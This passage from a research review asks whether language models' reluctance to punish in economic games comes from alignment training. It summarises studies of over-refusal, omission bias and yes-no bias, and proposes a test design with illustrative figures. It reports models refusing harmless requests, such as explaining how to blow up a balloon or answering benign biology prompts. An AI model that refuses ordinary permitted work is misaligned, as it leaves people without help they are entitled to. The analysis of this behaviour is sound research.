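The ultimatum game also doesn't fit either kind of avoidance well. Li and Shirado's prompt requires a number and offers no option to do nothing, so a low minimum is neither a refusal nor inaction. A model that tends to avoid rejecting people could still set a low minimum for that reason. Qwen3-8B may have this tendency, since it accepted 10 points in Bin Tareaf's altered game even though rejecting the offer would have earned it 40. A judgement that rejecting would lose points can't explain that choice, unless the model got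 the payoffs wrong.

### How safety training creates refusals

Training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. In one version of the data, each safe reply began with a standard refusal and then explained the problem, while in another, each safe reply gave only the explanation.

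After training on the full replies, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words. One model trained this way refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on the explanations alone, without the stock refusal sentence, Llama answered 71%. It still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one standard test, though compliance rose from 2% to 6% in another. Training on the stock refusal sentence therefore caused much of the unnecessary refusal, by encouraging the model to react to surface features of a request.

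Harmless words can also come to trigger refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 from which most refusals had already been removed. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, then tested it on harmless rewrites of them. For example, a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before training, the model refused about 4% of these rewrites. It refused all of them after training only on harmful requests, and 71% when the training also included ordinary instructions. With ordinary instructions included, it refused 45% of looser rewrites that shared less with the originals.

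These experiments show a possible cause, but its effect is probably smaller in released models. In a related test, Xue and colleagues' model refused about 96% of school mathematics problems, which would make a commercial assistant useless. The refusal rate fell to 1% when the training included harmless requests similar to the harmful ones.

Current models still refuse some harmless requests, depending on the topic and the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of its harmless biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%, although it had only 12 such prompts. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing in the whole biology test, which also included riskier prompts. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from under 1% to 87% when the framing changed.

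Developers closely restrict how models respond to biology requests, but taking points from a player in a game probably resembles few of the requests that models learn to refuse. If refusals matter in punishment games, they should be most common when the prompt describes realistic retaliation, such as damaging a business partner's income, and rare when it mentions only points.

### Did fine-tuning create the preference for inaction?

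*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of base and tuned models. It reports how several language models and 285 Americans responded to 22 moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did in dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule for a greater benefit.

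Generosity and a reluctance to intervene together look much like the asymmetry in economic games. A model could give freely because it favours altruism and leave unfair partners unpunished because it avoids acting, without having become more forgiving.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Neither the pretrained version nor Centaur, the version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chatbot use probably caused both biases.

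The base model's lack of bias is weak evidence by itself, because a model answering at random would also choose action and inaction equally often. Centaur makes the conclusion more convincing because it predicts people's choices well, so it is unlikely to be answering at random. Its results also suggest that the bias comes from what the chatbot training rewarded rather than from fine-tuning in general. But the comparison covers only one lineage and does not separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training. The models also had no points to lose in the dilemmas, so the results don't show whether the same bias affects costly punishment.

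Omission bias varies greatly even among tuned models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured it with pairs of scenarios that reverse the default. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can put the suffering animal down. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver intervenes. Ending the deer's suffering requires giving the instruction in the first version and letting the friend proceed in the second. A model that declines to act in both versions gets opposite outcomes, so its answers reflect a preference for inaction.

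| Model | Chose inaction in both versions | Chose action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% |

Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which moral theories disagree, and these produced more omission bias than randomly selected ones (30% on average, against 17%). Within each of the three model families they compared, the larger model showed less omission bias. All of these models had been post-trained, so post-training doesn't lead to a fixed level of omission bias.

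Gemini-2.0-Flash had the least omission bias and was the most inclined to act in both versions. It also punished in every one of Li and Shirado's trials. This suggests a link between low omission bias and punishing, but one model isn't enough to establish it, and the model's possible preference for Option A could explain the punishment results just as well.

The bias towards "no" is harder to connect with punishment. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models and separated the effects of the answer word, its position and the verdict it expresses. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a bias of −0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, and the model showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias by the usual measure, but it had a preference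 of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict once Huang controlled for word and position. A model that answers "no" to "Will you punish your partner?" may therefore be reacting to the form of the question.

### Avoidance does not rule out training as the cause

A model might punish rarely because it avoids harmful-sounding acts or prefers inaction. Alignment training can create both habits, so it could reduce punishment without making the model more forgiving or otherwise changing its social preferences.

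The reason a model avoids punishment affects what it does in other settings. A forgiving model should leave an unfair partner unpunished however the choice is described. A model that only avoids the word "punish" might impose a large penalty if it is called an "adjustment", and one that prefers not to act might let an automatic penalty go ahead.

### A test to separate the explanations

Small changes to Li and Shirado's second-party game are enough to tell these cases apart. The partner has kept the points, and a sanction would remove 30 of them. In the standard version, the prompt calls the sanction a punishment, and the model has to choose it and give up 6 points to impose it. Each other version changes one of these features. The percentages are invented to show how often three different models would allow the sanction.

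| Version | Avoids harmful-sounding acts | Prefers not to act | Finds the cost too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The prompt says "adjustment" | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| The sanction happens unless the model cancels it | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| The sanction is free | 10% | 10% | 70% |

All three models look equally lenient in the standard version, the only one most experiments include. A truly forgiving model would stay near 10% in every version and would cancel the automatic sanction even if it were free.

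A model may have more than one reason not to punish, so researchers should also test the changes in combination. Two names, two defaults and two prices make eight versions. Distinguishing a 10% punishment rate from a 30% rate takes about 60 trials per version, or 480 in all. Repeating every version with a neutral partner doubles the total to 960.

How models answer also matters. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, used a second model to classify the answers, and recorded refusals separately. In about 97.5% of the answers, the model committed to a course of action, so free text need not produce many evasive replies. Refusals need to be recorded separately when the sanction is automatic, because a refusal to answer would leave the sanction in place and could otherwise be counted as a decision to punish.

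Running the test on the base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of one lineage would show what training changed. If the tuned model punished less only when the prompt used the word "punishment", training would have taught it to avoid the word. If it punished less in all eight versions, including those with a free or automatic sanction, training would probably have made it more forgiving.
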